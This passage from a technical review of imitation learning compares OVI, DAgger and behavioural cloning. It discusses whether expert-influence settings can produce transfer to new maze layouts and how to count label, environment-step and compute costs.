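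*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the first case. Its method, OVI, queries the expert but doesn't have to reproduce the expert's policy. It only needs a network that can represent the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action and can be much simpler than the policy. If an expert chooses among equally good routes by some elaborate habit, its policy includes the habit, but its value function gives every route the same score. Viano and colleagues prove that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough to exploit this simplification in general.

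The experiments with OVI used small learners and an expert network 64 units wide. The interactive methods had ten rounds of queries and the offline methods had ten demonstrations. OVI outperformed cloning and DAgger, by the largest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, its theoretical guarantee requires many queries. The number grows with the fourth power of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error takes 16 times as many.

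### Can any of these settings produce transfer?

All these results compare the learner with the expert in the environment where the learner trained. Adjusting these settings is not a reliable way to make the learner match the expert in new layouts, because two experts could act identically everywhere in 100 training mazes but differently in maze 101. A learner that trains only in those 100 mazes receives the same labels, starting states and rewards from either expert, whatever the value of β, α, λ or w. It therefore learns the same policy from either expert and must fail to match at least one of them in maze 101.

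Zisselman and colleagues' theorem is the quantitative counterpart for behavioural cloning, since part of its bound does not shrink with more demonstrations of the same tasks.

Changing the expert's influence might still improve generalisation, although the argument rules out a guarantee. Many policies can fit the same training mazes, and the setting may affect which one the network learns. In Labyrinth, longer training on the same mazes made cloning much better in new ones, and a change in expert influence could conceivably have a similar effect. The existing maze results are not encouraging, since DAgger and SQIL, which mixes expert data into its practice, failed in nearly all the new 5×5 mazes. But those agents had the weak encoder and short training that also limited cloning.

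If the simulator can generate new layouts, the strength of the expert's influence, β, affects how much of that variety reaches the training data. In Mario, the game's level generator supplied varied stages, and an occasional move by the expert freed the character from an obstacle, so the learner could see more of each stage.

Expert starts can have the opposite effect. Expert states come only from mazes the expert has visited, so with α = 1 the learner starts every rollout in a demonstrated maze, even if the simulator could generate thousands of others. With α = 0.5, half of its rollouts could start in new mazes. A high α may therefore teach the demonstrated mazes fastest but prepare the learner poorly for new ones. Neither Swamy and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested this, because they trained and scored their agents on the same tasks.

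New layouts don't always require new labels. Sestini and colleagues' two-stage method pays for the extra variety with environment steps and computation instead.

### Counting all three costs

Comparing methods only by labels or only by environment steps can lead to choosing the more expensive one. Suppose method A needs 1,000 labels and a million environment steps, and method B needs 10,000 labels and 50,000 steps. If a person charges 5 cents per label and a million simulated steps cost $10, A costs $60 and B about $500. If the expert is a program that costs almost nothing to run, but each step on a real robot costs 1 cent, A costs $10,000 and B $500.

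The main experiments here measure different resources. Li and Zhang compare methods by labels, while Swamy and colleagues and Ren and colleagues compare them by environment steps. Weihs and colleagues report validation success at two points in training and give a rough figure for computation, but they do not compare how many labels and how much processor time the methods use. The Mario experiment comes closest to measuring transfer, because its stages were randomly generated and every schedule used the same number of labels, but it has no figures for computation and no separate score on the training stages. None of these experiments measures labels, environment steps and computation together with success in held-out layouts.

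Labyrinth would be convenient for this because its path-finding expert can label any maze. A researcher could use 2,400 labels to cover every non-goal tile of 100 mazes, or eight-move shortest paths through 300 mazes, and repeat both with several values of β or α. For each run, the researcher would report the labels, environment steps and processor hours used, and the success rates in training mazes and new ones. If success in new mazes rose with the number of training mazes but hardly changed with β or α, that would support the argument that variety matters more than expert influence. If success in new mazes changed greatly with β or α while the number of training mazes stayed fixed, that would count against the argument.
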